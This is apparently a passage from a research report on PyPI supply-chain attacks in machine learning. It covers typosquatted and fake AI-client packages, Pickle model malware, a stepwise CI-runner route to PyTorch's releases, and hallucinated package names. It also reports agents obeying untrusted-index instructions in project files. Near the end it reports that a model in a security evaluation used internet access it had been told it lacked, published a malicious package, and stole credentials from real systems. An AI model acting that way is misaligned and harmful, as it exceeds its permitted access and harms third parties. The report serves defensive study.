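An attacker needs only a PyPI account and an unregistered name to publish a lookalike package, whereas publishing a malicious version of `lightning` or `mistralai` required permission to publish under that project's name. The hard part is getting people to install the lookalike by mistake.

Besides typosquatting, attackers use combosquatting, which adds a word to a real package's name. Vu, Pashchenko and colleagues study both in *Typosquatting and Combosquatting Attacks on the Python Ecosystem*. The security company Check Point gives the example `pandas-sdk`, which sounds like an official toolkit for the data library pandas. Some attackers choose a name that would suit an AI tool, such as `nebulallm`, without imitating a particular product.

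### The misspellings of March 2024

On 26 March 2024, somebody began uploading packages to PyPI under misspelled versions of popular package names. The security company Phylum (2024) counted 212 in a first wave and 354 in a second, which began after a break of about 20 hours. The first wave imitated general tools such as `requests`, a library for web requests. The second included 29 misspellings of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and 26 of PyTorch.

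The attacker used a separate account for each package, which made the packages harder to connect. PyPI removed the first wave, but the second followed. PyPI stopped accepting new accounts and new projects from 02:16 to 12:56 UTC on 28 March, according to Python Infrastructure's *PyPI New User Registration and New Project Creation Temporarily Suspended* (2024). The suspension also blocked genuine new projects for those 10 hours and 40 minutes.

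The malicious code ran during installation, but only on Windows. It downloaded a program that collected browser passwords, cookies, Discord login tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and documents whose names suggested they contained secrets. The program also tried to replace wallet applications with altered copies. The attack put researchers' Windows laptops at risk, but not the Linux servers on which most people train large models.

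Many of the names were unlikely to fool anyone. Check Point notes that random variations such as `tensoflom` are less convincing than common keyboard slips. Phylum points out that PyTorch's package is named `torch`, so a victim would have had to type `pytorch` instead and misspell it. Another 67 packages had names based on "requirements". Phylum thinks they may have targeted people who forget the option that tells pip to read a requirements file. Those people would also have had to misspell the file's name.

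Nikolai Tschacher showed in 2016, using harmless test packages, that people do mistype package names. But Check Point and Phylum counted only the malicious packages, not the people who installed them. In *Hobby hunter notes* (2024), Kamil Mankowski of CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team, called the chances of compromising a real system "slim to negligible". He based this on how easily scanners could spot the code and how quickly PyPI removed it, rather than on installation data. Unlike most people who wrote about the campaign, he did not work for a company that sells malware detection.

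### Fake clients for AI products

Programs usually send requests to a commercial AI model through a client, a package that handles the connection. In November 2023, the month OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, someone uploaded `gptplus`, a supposed client for that model. The same account uploaded `claudeai-eng`, a supposed client for Anthropic's Claude.

Kaspersky's *JarkaStealer in PyPI repository* reports that both packages connected to a demonstration version of ChatGPT and returned real answers, so they seemed to work. Importing either package also downloaded a credential stealer called JarkaStealer, along with the Java software needed to run it if the machine had none. The malware took screenshots and stole browser data and login tokens for applications such as Telegram and Steam. It did not install itself permanently, so it ran only when somebody used the package.

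The two packages stayed on PyPI for about a year, until the security company Kaspersky reported them. Kaspersky (2024) found no sign that the attacker was targeting a particular organisation and said all the victims appeared to be individual users.

The fake DeepSeek clients lasted less than half an hour. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had become widely known outside China in January 2025. On 29 January, somebody uploaded `deepseeek` and `deepseekai`. Positive Technologies' *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index* gives the times in UTC:

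- 15:52: the attacker publishes `deepseeek`
- 16:13: the attacker publishes `deepseekai`
- 16:21: PyPI quarantines both after a report from Positive Technologies, a security company
- 16:41 to 16:42: PyPI deletes them

Each package added a terminal command. Running it started the malware, which sent the attacker details of the machine and all its environment variables. Comments in the code suggested that the attacker had written it with an AI assistant.

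Dark Reading's *AI Malware Dressed Up as DeepSeek Packages Lurk in PyPi* attributes the attackers' choice of DeepSeek to developers' rush to use the new technology. When a model comes out, people want to try it before they know what its official package is called, or whether it has one. They could reasonably guess `deepseekai`, and an AI coding assistant might make up a similar name. Users of an established library can look for its usual maintainers and a long release history, but even the genuine client for a new product may have neither.

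A fake client is also a good way to steal API keys. The genuine client needs a key, so users expect to provide one, often in an environment variable.

Kaspersky suggested that the age of the account behind `gptplus` could have warned users, since the account was a few days old when it published the package. Checking account age would not have exposed the DeepSeek uploader, whose account dated from June 2023 but had no other activity.

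Attackers were still using AI-themed names in 2026. OffSeq's *nebulallm (PyPI) · Malicious Code* (2026), an entry in a threat database, describes a package reported on 25 October. Installing version 1.4.3 downloaded a script, which fetched a Windows program library. OffSeq classifies the package as typosquatting but does not name a product it imitates, give a download count, or explain what the final program did.

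### Malware inside a model file

In May 2025, an attacker published three packages, `aliyun-ai-labs-snippets-sdk`, `ai-labs-snippets-sdk` and `aliyun-ai-labs-sdk`, and presented them as a toolkit for the AI services of Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud business. The malicious code was in a PyTorch model file included in the packages.

PyTorch models are basically zipped Pickle files, as ReversingLabs explains. Pickle is Python's format for saving objects, and a Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding them. Those instructions can tell Python to call a function, so opening a file from an attacker can run the attacker's code. The attack worked in four steps:

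1. A program imported the package.
2. The package's startup code loaded a file called `model.pt`.
3. While rebuilding the supposed model, Python decoded and ran the hidden code.
4. That code sent information about the user and the machine to the attacker.

JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* (2025) and OSV's *MAL-2025-5094* (2025) describe the loading process in the same way. Someone who read only the packages' Python code would have seen it load a model, which is normal for an AI toolkit. According to SC Media, ReversingLabs, which sells security tools, described such tools as "at a primitive level" in detecting malicious models.

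The malware collected the username, the network address and the Git configuration. SC Media adds that it also looked for the organisation the machine belonged to and for developers connected with AliMeeting, a video-conferencing program. This information would help an attacker work out who had installed the package, but it would not by itself give access to a cloud account. The attacker may have wanted to identify useful victims first, though nobody has established this.

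The model file made the malware harder to find, but victims still had to choose the wrong package and import it.

### What a download count includes

Help Net Security's *DeepSeek’s popularity exploited to push malicious packages via PyPI* (2025) says people downloaded the fake DeepSeek clients 36 times. SecurityWeek's *Developers Targeted With Malware Disguised as DeepSeek Package* says more than 200. Both figures come from the same data. Positive Technologies counted 36 downloads by pip and a mirroring tool, and another 186 by other means. It also published a breakdown by country, which gives these totals:

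| Tool that fetched the file | Downloads | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| pip | 18 | installation, or a scanner that uses pip |
| bandersnatch | 18 | copying PyPI to a mirror |
| Web browser | 63 | saving the file, perhaps to examine it |
| The `requests` library | 36 | an automated script, such as a scanner |
| Other | 83 | unknown |

These add up to 218, four fewer than the company's total. Only 18 clearly came from an installer, and the malware did not run until somebody typed the package's command, so there may have been no successful thefts.

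Download counts can also miss victims. The tool bandersnatch copies packages from PyPI to other servers, called mirrors, and PyPI's figures do not include installs from them. Eight of the 18 bandersnatch downloads came from China. A mirror may keep offering a malicious package after PyPI has deleted it.

Kaspersky's figure for `gptplus` and `claudeai-eng` also needs caution. It reported more than 1,700 downloads for the two packages together, or about five a day over a year. The two DeepSeek fakes received more than 200 downloads in under half an hour, mostly from browsers, scripts and unidentified tools, so automated downloads could make up much of Kaspersky's total. However, Kaspersky's data came from outside monitoring services, which may have filtered out some of this traffic. SC Media's *Fake ChatGPT, Claude PyPI packages spread JarkaStealer malware* made the figure sound more alarming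 by reporting that users had installed each package more than 1,700 times.

Other lookalikes may have had few victims too. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found 116 malicious packages with more than 10,000 downloads in 2023. If that is the combined total, as seems likely, the average was under 100 downloads per package, and scanners and mirrors alone could account for that many.

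PyPI may not catch every lookalike this quickly. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) mentions a package, unrelated to machine learning, that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Guo and colleagues also used their own detection tool to find 219 previously unnoticed malicious packages, which PyPI confirmed.

### Why the machine-learning share is unknown

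Public data does not show what share of malicious packages on PyPI imitate machine-learning tools. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (Ryan, Ifti and colleagues, 2025) describes the main collections, including one with more than 10,000 malicious Python packages and another from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). These collections mainly record whether a package is malicious, not what its name was meant to suggest. To estimate the share, someone would have to sort the names by subject and decide whether to count imitations of general tools that machine-learning researchers also use.

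Existing labels can be inconsistent. An entry in OSV's *MAL-2025-1971*, the OpenSSF record for `deepseekai`, places the package in a generic category for penetration tests, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. Nothing in Positive Technologies' report suggests that the package was part of such a test.

By Phylum's count, 55 of the 566 lookalike packages in the March 2024 campaign, or just under 10%, imitated TensorFlow or PyTorch. Adding the 38 misspellings of Matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs, raises the share to about 16%. These percentages reflect one attacker's choices over two days, so they can't be generalized to PyPI as a whole.

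The security company Mend.io described the same campaign in *Over 100 Malicious Packages Target Popular ML PyPi Libraries*. It counted Matplotlib and Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, as machine-learning libraries. Phylum's figures for TensorFlow and PyTorch add up to only about half of Mend.io's total.

Security companies also disagreed about the size of the whole campaign. Checkmarx counted 365 packages and Check Point at least 500, according to TechRadar's *PyPI stops signing up new users to try and block malware campaign*. The Chinese company QiAnXin counted 582 malicious packages, but that total includes 20 trial uploads, 11 of them versions of a single package.

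Even an accurate count of packages would overstate the number of separate attacks. Guo and colleagues extracted malicious code from 8,543 packages and found only 2,283 distinct pieces, because attackers often release the same code under many names. Counting each campaign once would give an attacker who uploaded 500 packages with misspelled names the same weight as one who uploaded one convincing fake client.

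Cisco Talos' *The serpents tongue luring the python out of its den* reports that 17% of the reviewed advisories in GitHub's public database concern Python packages. The database also covers accidental security flaws, and the figure does not separate out machine-learning packages, so it does not measure how common attacks on those packages are.

### Lookalikes and hijacked releases

The March 2024 campaign alone produced far more malicious packages than all the hijacks of AI projects described above. But unlike a hijacked release, a lookalike normally reaches only people who make a mistake.

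Download counts, though flawed, show the difference between lookalike packages and compromised releases of popular ones. The two compromised LiteLLM releases of March 2026 had over 119,000 downloads in about two and a half hours, roughly 70 times as many as Kaspersky reported for the fake ChatGPT and Claude clients in a year. Mankowski also considered hidden backdoors in popular libraries a more serious threat than the obvious malware he usually found on PyPI.

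If a researcher misspells a package name in a shared requirements file and enters a lookalike's name by mistake, everyone who installs from that file will get the malicious package. Even a single installation can do serious harm if it is on a machine that holds a laboratory's cloud keys.

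## What deliberate attacks by researchers have shown

The attacks described so far are ones that somebody noticed, and usually only the attackers know how many machines each one reached. Researchers who carry out an attack can count the machines that run their code and list the credentials they obtain. They can also find weaknesses that no known criminal has used. In 2023, two researchers gained write access to storage that held PyTorch's production releases, whereas the `torchtriton` attack had affected only nightly builds. Such tests can't show how often criminals or states try the same thing.

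### Tschacher's misspelled packages

Over several months in 2015 and 2016, Nikolai Tschacher uploaded 214 packages with deceptive names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the index for the Ruby language, for his bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg. An algorithm generated 166 of the names, according to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*. Tschacher thought up other misspellings himself, and he also used the names of modules that come with a language but that nobody had registered on its index.

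Installing one of these packages ran a small program that warned the user of a possible typing error. It reported to a university server which operating system the machine ran and whether the installer had administrator rights. On Linux and Mac machines, it also sent earlier pip commands from the user's command history.

Tschacher's *Typosquatting package managers* (2016) reports 45,334 requests to the server from 17,289 network addresses, 15,221 of which had installed a package from PyPI. The number of addresses is the better estimate of how many machines ran the program, because pip ran it twice during each installation. The estimate is inexact because an office can share one address and a laptop can use several. IQT, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, notes that two of the machines were on the US military's `.mil` domain.

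Tschacher gives two figures for the share of machines that ran the program with administrator rights, 50% and "at least 43.6%", probably because he divided by different totals. He counted 8,552 such machines, which is 49.5% of the network addresses and 43.6% of the 19,603 "distinct interactions" he lists elsewhere.

The most successful name, `urllib2`, was the correct name of a module built into Python 2, so people were trying to install something they already had. It drew 3,929 installations in just under two weeks, compared with an average of 92 for all the packages. Another popular name was `bs4`, which programs use to import the web-page reader Beautiful Soup, although its package on PyPI is called `beautifulsoup4`.

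The command histories showed that people make the same mistake with machine-learning libraries. On 89 of the 1,454 machines that sent a history, somebody had tried to install `scikit`, presumably meaning the library scikit-learn. Programs import that library as `sklearn`, and people still confuse the two names. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) found that a placeholder package called `sklearn` had about 1.8 million downloads in 30 days, even though it only tells users to install scikit-learn.

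Tschacher's test shows that a student could get code onto thousands of machines without breaking into anything. It is weaker evidence of how long a criminal could have continued because, as Tschacher admits, he can't tell how much the university's name discouraged security researchers from stopping him.

### Birsan's internal package names

Alex Birsan used dependency confusion, which doesn't require anyone to make a typing error. He found the names of packages on companies' internal indexes and, according to Jennings's *Lesson from supply chain attacks*, published packages with the same names and higher version numbers on public indexes. The method worked with the installers for JavaScript, Ruby and Python.

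Birsan published his results in February 2021. His code had run at 35 companies, including Microsoft, PayPal, Netflix and Tesla, according to CPO Magazine's *Researcher Hacks 35 Major Companies In A Mock Supply Chain Attack*. AppleInsider's *Researcher breaches Apple, Microsoft, and others with installer attack* reports that the code reached several machines on Apple's internal network.

According to *10th February 2021* (Willison, 2021), the companies paid him more than $130,000 for reporting the flaw. These payments are better evidence than a download count, because a company has a reason to check a report before paying for it. But 35 counts only the companies where he succeeded, so we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many he tried. It also covers three programming languages, so the number of companies exposed through Python could be much smaller.

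Within about a week, other people had published hundreds of packages on npm that copied the method. Jennings believed that these people were copycat researchers and that some had bad intentions. The `torchtriton` attack followed less than two years later.

### How a corrected typo led to PyTorch's releases

In 2023, John Stawinski and Adnan Khan looked for a way to tamper with genuine PyTorch releases. They published their test in 2024.

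GitHub normally runs CI workflows on temporary machines that it discards after each job. A project can also connect its own machines, called self-hosted runners. If the project doesn't wipe a runner between jobs, a program left behind by one job can spy on the next. Praetorian's *TensorFlow Supply Chain Compromise via Self-Hosted Runner Attack* explains that AI projects often use their own machines because they need more computing power than GitHub's machines provide.

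Khan had already found a flaw of this kind at GitHub. In *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (2023), he writes that he could very likely have added malicious code to the system images GitHub uses for its temporary machines. GitHub paid him $20,000.

By default, GitHub asks a project's maintainers to approve workflows started by newcomers, but not those started by anyone whose contribution the project has accepted before. At PyTorch, this let the researchers go from a trivial correction to publishing rights:

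1. They corrected a typo in a documentation file. When PyTorch accepted the correction, they became contributors.
2. They opened a pull request that ran their own program on three of PyTorch's machines. No maintainer had to approve it.
3. The program kept running after the job had ended, with full control of the machine.
4. When a more privileged PyTorch workflow ran on the same machine, they copied its temporary GitHub token.
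5. They used such a token to start another workflow that had access to longer-lived credentials, and copied those too.

DevClass and SecurityWeek describe the same attack route. The ordinary pull-request trigger gives a stranger's job no secrets, but the researchers took secrets from later jobs on the same machine.

The stolen credentials included tokens for two of PyTorch's bot accounts, which had access to more than 93 repositories. The researchers believed they could have added code to PyTorch's main branch by having one bot propose a change, another approve it and a third merge it, but they didn't try. The LiteLLM attacker of October 2026 similarly used three engineers' accounts to get around a two-person rule.

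The researchers proved that they could alter a published PyTorch release by adding Stawinski's name to the title of version 2.0.1 on GitHub. They also took Amazon cloud keys and confirmed that these let them write to the storage holding PyTorch's production files. They did not know which download services used that storage, so the test does not prove that a malicious file there would have reached people who installed PyTorch with pip.

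Khan and Stawinski found a more direct route to PyPI through TensorFlow but did not use it, to avoid disrupting Google's systems. The project had a self-hosted runner with the same weakness, and one workflow on it used a PyPI token to upload TensorFlow packages. An attacker who controlled the runner could have stolen the token while that workflow was running. The researchers learned this from the public workflow files and logs. Google accepted their report as a critical supply-chain flaw.

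Neither test shows whether the project would have caught a real attacker. At PyTorch, the researchers deleted the records of their first jobs, and Stawinski doubted that anyone would have noticed those jobs among the many others. But they stopped once they could prove the danger and never published a malicious release for anyone to detect.

### What PyTorch and TensorFlow changed

Google blocked the attack on TensorFlow within the month. Maintainers now had to approve workflows from every fork, including those of earlier contributors, so an attacker would have had to get malicious code past a maintainer. TensorFlow also gave workflows on its self-hosted runners read-only GitHub tokens, so an attacker could no longer use a stolen one to change the repository.

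The repair at PyTorch took longer, and the public knows less about it. The researchers reported the flaw on 9 August 2023 to Meta, which handled security reports for the project. On 16 October, Meta said it considered the problem mitigated, but the researchers disagreed. Meta paid them $5,000 in December, plus 10% for the delay. According to the researchers, PyTorch chose not to require approval for every outside contribution and added other controls instead. The researchers had not studied these controls closely enough to say whether they worked.

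Another researcher, Marcus Young, had run his own code on one of PyTorch's machines earlier in 2023 and received $10,000 for reporting it. Khan and Stawinski still got in by a similar route.

Other projects had the same kind of weakness. Legit Security's *GitHub, PyTorch and More Organizations Found Vulnerable to Self-Hosted Runner Attacks* names Microsoft's DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. According to Praetorian, the campaign produced dozens of reports and more than $250,000 in rewards. These totals, like those from Birsan's test, include only successes.

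### Package names that AI models invent

When AI models write code, they sometimes refer to packages that do not exist, an error known as package hallucination. An attacker can register a package under one of these invented names and wait for the model's users to install it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the term for this attack, "slopsquatting".

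A package name invented by a model is useful to an attacker only if the model repeats it and nobody has registered it. The attacker has to upload the malicious package before the victim asks the model for code, so a name the model produces only once is useless. If somebody else already owns the name, the victim gets that owner's package. PyPI also refuses to register some names.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study to measure how often language models recommend packages that do not exist. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the package names against lists of existing packages. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers collected 205,474 different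 invented names. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, according to the security company Socket.

To find out whether the names recurred, they reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that 43% of the invented names from these prompts came back every time. Of the invented names, 81% came from only one of the 16 models, so an attacker would usually have to study the model that the victims use.

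### How the rate has changed since 2024

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. The rates were higher for Python alone, from 4.38% to 5.95%.

Small open models still suggest nonexistent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models and reports an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python. Nearly half the packages suggested by one 1.5-billion-parameter model did not exist.

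| Models | Year of models or test | Share of packages that did not exist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the 16 | 2024 | 3.59% |
| Commercial models, average | 2024 | 5.2% |
| Open models, average | 2024 | 21.7% |
| Five newer models from leading developers | 2026 | 3.63% to 5.02% |
| Eight open models, Python only | 2026 | 24.7% |

The best rate has hardly moved in two years. The clearest change is that a leading open model, DeepSeek V3.2, can now match the commercial ones, with a rate of 4.80%.

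Small differences between the years mean little because the measured rate depends heavily on how researchers check the names. Churilov first reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, then checked every name against the live indexes and lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. The largest correction was for packages whose import name differs from their PyPI name, as with `sklearn`. He had counted correct import statements for these packages as errors. If the 2024 figures include the same mistake, the older models' true error rates were lower than the table shows.

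Churilov's test could also understate the current rate. Spracklen and colleagues published their prompts in January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them during training. All five models date from March 2026 or earlier, so the results may not hold for later ones.

### Whether anyone registers the invented names

All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 of them for PyPI. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several AI companies at once. But when Churilov sent PyPI an earlier version of the list, PyPI said that outsiders could register only 41 of the names.

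That list became public by accident on 30 April 2026 and stayed online for about six months, so Churilov could compare the published names with invented names he never published. About 1% of each group was registered in that time, or 25 names out of 2,282. He found no sign that publication had encouraged registrations, whereas many copycats followed Birsan's disclosure. But the comparison was too small to detect an effect weaker than a rise from about 1% to 10%.

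One of the 25 registrations, on npm, contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or to people protecting the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had carried malware until the indexes removed it. Attackers have therefore used some of these names, though possibly for reasons unrelated to AI.

People do install packages under invented names. *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (Pan, 2026) reports that a security researcher registered an empty package under one such name, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Many of these downloads may have come from scanners and mirrors. More tellingly, Pan reports that the name also appeared in the installation instructions of a large technology company's public repository, where other people could copy it.

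### AI agents that install packages themselves

The rates above come from models that only wrote code. A coding agent can also run the installer, which returns an error if the package doesn't exist, so the agent can correct the name. Once an attacker has registered the name, the installer no longer returns that error.

Agents rarely add new packages to existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests and found that 1.3% added a new dependency. Three-quarters of those specified a version. The figures cover submitted changes, so they may miss packages that an agent installed only while working.

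Bagmar and Saraf prepared Python projects with harmful setup instructions and asked agents to install everything the projects needed, without mentioning security. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software through which a model runs commands.

The agents corrected obvious misspellings such as `tranformers` in nearly every run. But some accepted `azurecore` in place of the real `azure-core`, and almost all installed packages from an untrusted index if the project's files contained instructions to do so. The harness mattered as much as the model. In one attack using an untrusted index, the same model avoided the package in all 10 runs with one harness but in only 9 of 30 with another. In a variant of that attack, the second harness did better.

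An agent that refused every extra package index would fail to set up many genuine projects. Bagmar and Saraf found the address of PyTorch's index for GPU builds in more than 10,000 requirements files on GitHub, although they describe such counts as rough.

### A malicious package published during an evaluation

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had published a malicious package on PyPI during a security exercise. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model found that a fictional company's setup instructions named a package that did not exist, and it registered that name. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's automated defences removed it, and it ran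 on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner. The model stole credentials from it and used them to get further into the company's systems.

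## Measurements of how packages are pinned, updated and released

People who consider machine-learning researchers unusually exposed to supply-chain attacks usually argue that researchers install the newest versions of packages, rarely pin them, and use tools with long chains of dependencies. Each of these can be measured, but no study seems to have applied the same measure of pinning to machine-learning projects and other Python projects, so the comparison remains untested.

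One earlier study compared data-science projects with other Python projects, but only for coding style. Van Oort, Cruz and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Prevalence of Code Smells in Machine Learning projects* that the study's researchers ignored the projects' own lists of requirements. The researchers inferred dependencies from the import statements in the code because they found no other reliable method practical.

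### Version pins in machine-learning repositories

The oldest figures come from *An Empirical Study of the Dependency Networks of Deep Learning Libraries*, by Han, Deng and colleagues. They sampled 1,150 GitHub projects that used TensorFlow, PyTorch or the older framework Theano, with data up to December 2019. About a third of the TensorFlow and PyTorch projects, and a fifth of the Theano projects, didn't specify a framework version. Some of these had no requirements file, and others named the framework without a version.

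Van Oort and colleagues tried to install 74 finished projects, mostly from research papers and Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The requirements file worked unchanged in 42 of them. The researchers had to generate, write or repair one for the other 32.

Many of the faulty files did contain exact versions and looked like the output of `pip freeze`, which lists every package in the current environment with its version number. Such a list is hard to maintain, but it fixes the versions of transitive dependencies too, so a list made before a hijack would normally keep the malicious version out. PyPI warns that such a list is still not a lock file, which must also record a hash for each package file.

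Some of these lists included operating-system packages. Van Oort and colleagues took this as a sign that whoever made the list had run pip with administrator rights. Any malicious code that ran during installation would have had the same rights.

There is little evidence on how many machine-learning projects use lock files. Poetry and Pipenv both produce them, but while choosing projects to study, van Oort and colleagues found only one that used Poetry and none that used Pipenv. That was before uv, another tool that produces lock files, existed, and nobody seems to have published a newer count for machine learning. Lock files are also harder to generate for Python than for some other languages. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) tried to generate them for repositories that had none. It succeeded with over 96% of the Rust repositories but a smaller share of the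 Python ones, and attributed this to Python's many competing build tools. It used only Poetry for the Python repositories, so another tool might have worked on some of those that failed.

The most recent evidence on pinning is *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which examined the repositories of 52 open language models. Only 30 had a file listing their dependencies, or 33 by another count in the same paper.

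Liu and colleagues do not report what share of the listed versions were exact pins, but their other figures allow an estimate. Known vulnerabilities affected 19.8% of the exact pins, 28.5% of the looser constraints and 23.2% of all constraints together. If every constraint belonged to one of those two groups and *p* is the share of exact pins, then

19.8*p* + 28.5(1 − *p*) = 23.2

which gives *p* ≈ 0.61. So about three-fifths of the stated constraints were exact. This estimate probably leaves out packages listed without any version, and it says nothing about the 19 or more repositories that had no list.

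For comparison, *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) covers npm, where projects most often allow a range of versions for each dependency. Exact pins are the second most common choice and have become more popular since about 2020. Developers of language models therefore don't look unusually careless compared with JavaScript programmers, but the two groups use different tools and conventions, and testing the claim requires a different comparison.

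Companies may also manage dependencies better than public repositories suggest. According to *Project smells* (2022), machine-learning engineers in one industrial setting managed them better than the open-source projects in an earlier study, although practice varied between projects and people. Some engineers thought that hand-written requirements files worked well for disciplined, experienced users but were easy for less experienced colleagues to misuse.

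All these studies except the last are also limited because they use public repositories. A repository shows what its author chose to publish, often at the end of a project, but doesn't record the packages the author installed while trying things out.

### How quickly projects take new releases

Han and colleagues found that only 3% of the TensorFlow projects specified version 2.0, which had come out about three months before the data ended in December 2019. Most TensorFlow and PyTorch projects used a recent version that was not the latest. They suggest that users were avoiding incompatible changes and the work of upgrading. Only 0.3% of the PyTorch projects specified the latest version, but this figure means little because that version came out after the data ended.

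Of the 708 TensorFlow projects, 645 had no recorded change of TensorFlow version. The same was true of 313 of the 339 PyTorch projects. Projects that did change version switched to a TensorFlow release an average of 104 days after it came out, and to a PyTorch release an average of 81 days after. A project that waits that long will not install a malicious release that PyPI removes within hours or days.

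But this method detects an update only when someone edits the requirements file. A project that states no version needs no edit, because each new installation gets the newest release. The slow updaters in these figures and the third of projects without a stated version therefore face different risks. The figures also cover only the frameworks, where an upgrade can break a lot of code. A researcher might keep the same version of PyTorch for a year and still install every new release of a smaller package such as LiteLLM.

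Some projects adopt security fixes faster. In the language-model repositories that Liu and colleagues studied, half of the relevant version updates came within 11 days of a release containing the fix. But only nine of the 52 repositories had accepted any change that dealt with a vulnerability, so the 11-day figure describes an active minority.

Their results also show the risk of staying on old versions. The model StarCoder, for example, pinned exact versions of `tqdm`, a progress-bar library, and `transformers`, and both had known vulnerabilities. These were accidental flaws, which an attacker must still find a way to exploit, whereas a hijacked release contains working malware.

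Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers use nightly builds, but some people have used them for finished projects. Van Oort and colleagues found requirements files that named TensorFlow nightlies no longer available on PyPI.

### The size of dependency trees

*PyPitfall* (2025) covers 378,573 packages across PyPI. On average, each has 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 transitive ones, with 2.3 levels of dependencies below it. The deepest tree has 23 levels, but the most common depth is one. The 129.6 figure counts a package each time it appears in the same tree, so an installation would bring in fewer distinct packages.

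Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, mapped 13,486 packages related to language models, of which 10,354 were on PyPI. Their trees had 91 packages on average, and the longest chain on PyPI had a depth of nine when they counted only the latest versions. These numbers are not directly comparable with those for PyPI as a whole, because the trees run in the opposite direction. Each starts from a package that others need and branches out to the packages that use it. The researchers also excluded general-purpose packages, which make up much of a real installation.

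Their map is more useful for judging how far one malicious release could spread. The median tree had only two packages, while the 100 largest trees held 77% of the total, so only a few packages would give an attacker wide reach. More than 1,300 packages depended directly or indirectly on the `transformers` library alone.

In *Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI*, Gao, He and colleagues (2023) used PyPI data from November 2021 to trace packages built on the two main frameworks, 2,567 on TensorFlow and 3,278 on PyTorch. In the TensorFlow group, 65% of packages had no link to any other package in the group except the framework itself, compared with 38% in the PyTorch group. More of the PyTorch packages were therefore exposed to one another as well as to the framework.

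Gao and colleagues then checked whether packages use the dependencies they declare within these groups. In a random sample, 93% of the TensorFlow packages and 99% of the PyTorch packages imported these dependencies. This matters because some malware runs only when a package is imported.

It is not known whether a typical machine-learning installation brings in more packages than, say, a typical web application. To find out, someone would have to install a sample of each and count the distinct packages.

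### What LiteLLM's users had pinned

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM provides a more direct measurement, because it shows which version requirements would have accepted a real malicious release. The day after the attack, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* listed all 2,337 packages on PyPI that directly required LiteLLM. Of these, 2,054 (88%) would have accepted one of the malicious versions. Daniel Hnyk did the analysis, according to Willison.

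| How the package required LiteLLM | Packages | Share | Accepted a malicious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No version limit | 283 | 12% | yes |
| Minimum version only | 1,388 | 59% | yes |
| Maximum version, set too high to exclude 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 383 | 16% | yes |
| Maximum version below 1.82 | 74 | 3% | no |
| Exact pin to a safe version | 209 | 9% | no |

The analysis in FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* (2026) used each package's latest version and its requirements at the time of the attack, so limits that maintainers tightened afterwards did not affect the result. It covers only direct dependents and therefore misses packages that received LiteLLM through another package.

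Library authors have a good reason to accept a range of versions, so the 88% does not mean that 88% of maintainers were careless. If one library required exactly LiteLLM 1.80.0 and another exactly 1.81.0, nobody could install both in the same environment. Accepting a range leaves the exact choice to the person who builds the final application. That person can use a lock file, and FutureSearch notes that one made before the attack would have protected the build whatever versions the libraries allowed. But a lock file in a library's own repository does not protect people who install the library from PyPI.

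PyPI estimated from download counts that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute. The malicious versions had 780 downloads a minute, which is 46% of that rate.

This estimate is rough. The attack took place on a Tuesday during European working hours, when traffic was probably above the weekly average. If so, the true unpinned share was lower. However, the same calculation gives 60% using FutureSearch's count of 46,996 malicious downloads in 46 minutes, a shorter window than PyPI's account supports.

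The 88% and 40–50% figures are consistent because they are weighted differently. The 88% figure counts every dependent package equally, including those that hardly anyone uses. The 40–50% figure gives more weight to users who install most often, some of whom had lock files. FutureSearch's data on installers fits this explanation. Downloads of safe versions came more often through uv, whose projects usually have a lock file, while pip accounted for 71% of the downloads of 1.82.8. FutureSearch goes too far in treating each of those pip downloads as a separate infected environment, because security scanners also use pip.

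LiteLLM is an AI tool, so these figures describe part of the field. They can't show that AI developers pin dependencies less than other developers do, because nobody has published the same analysis for a comparable package outside AI.

### How securely projects publish

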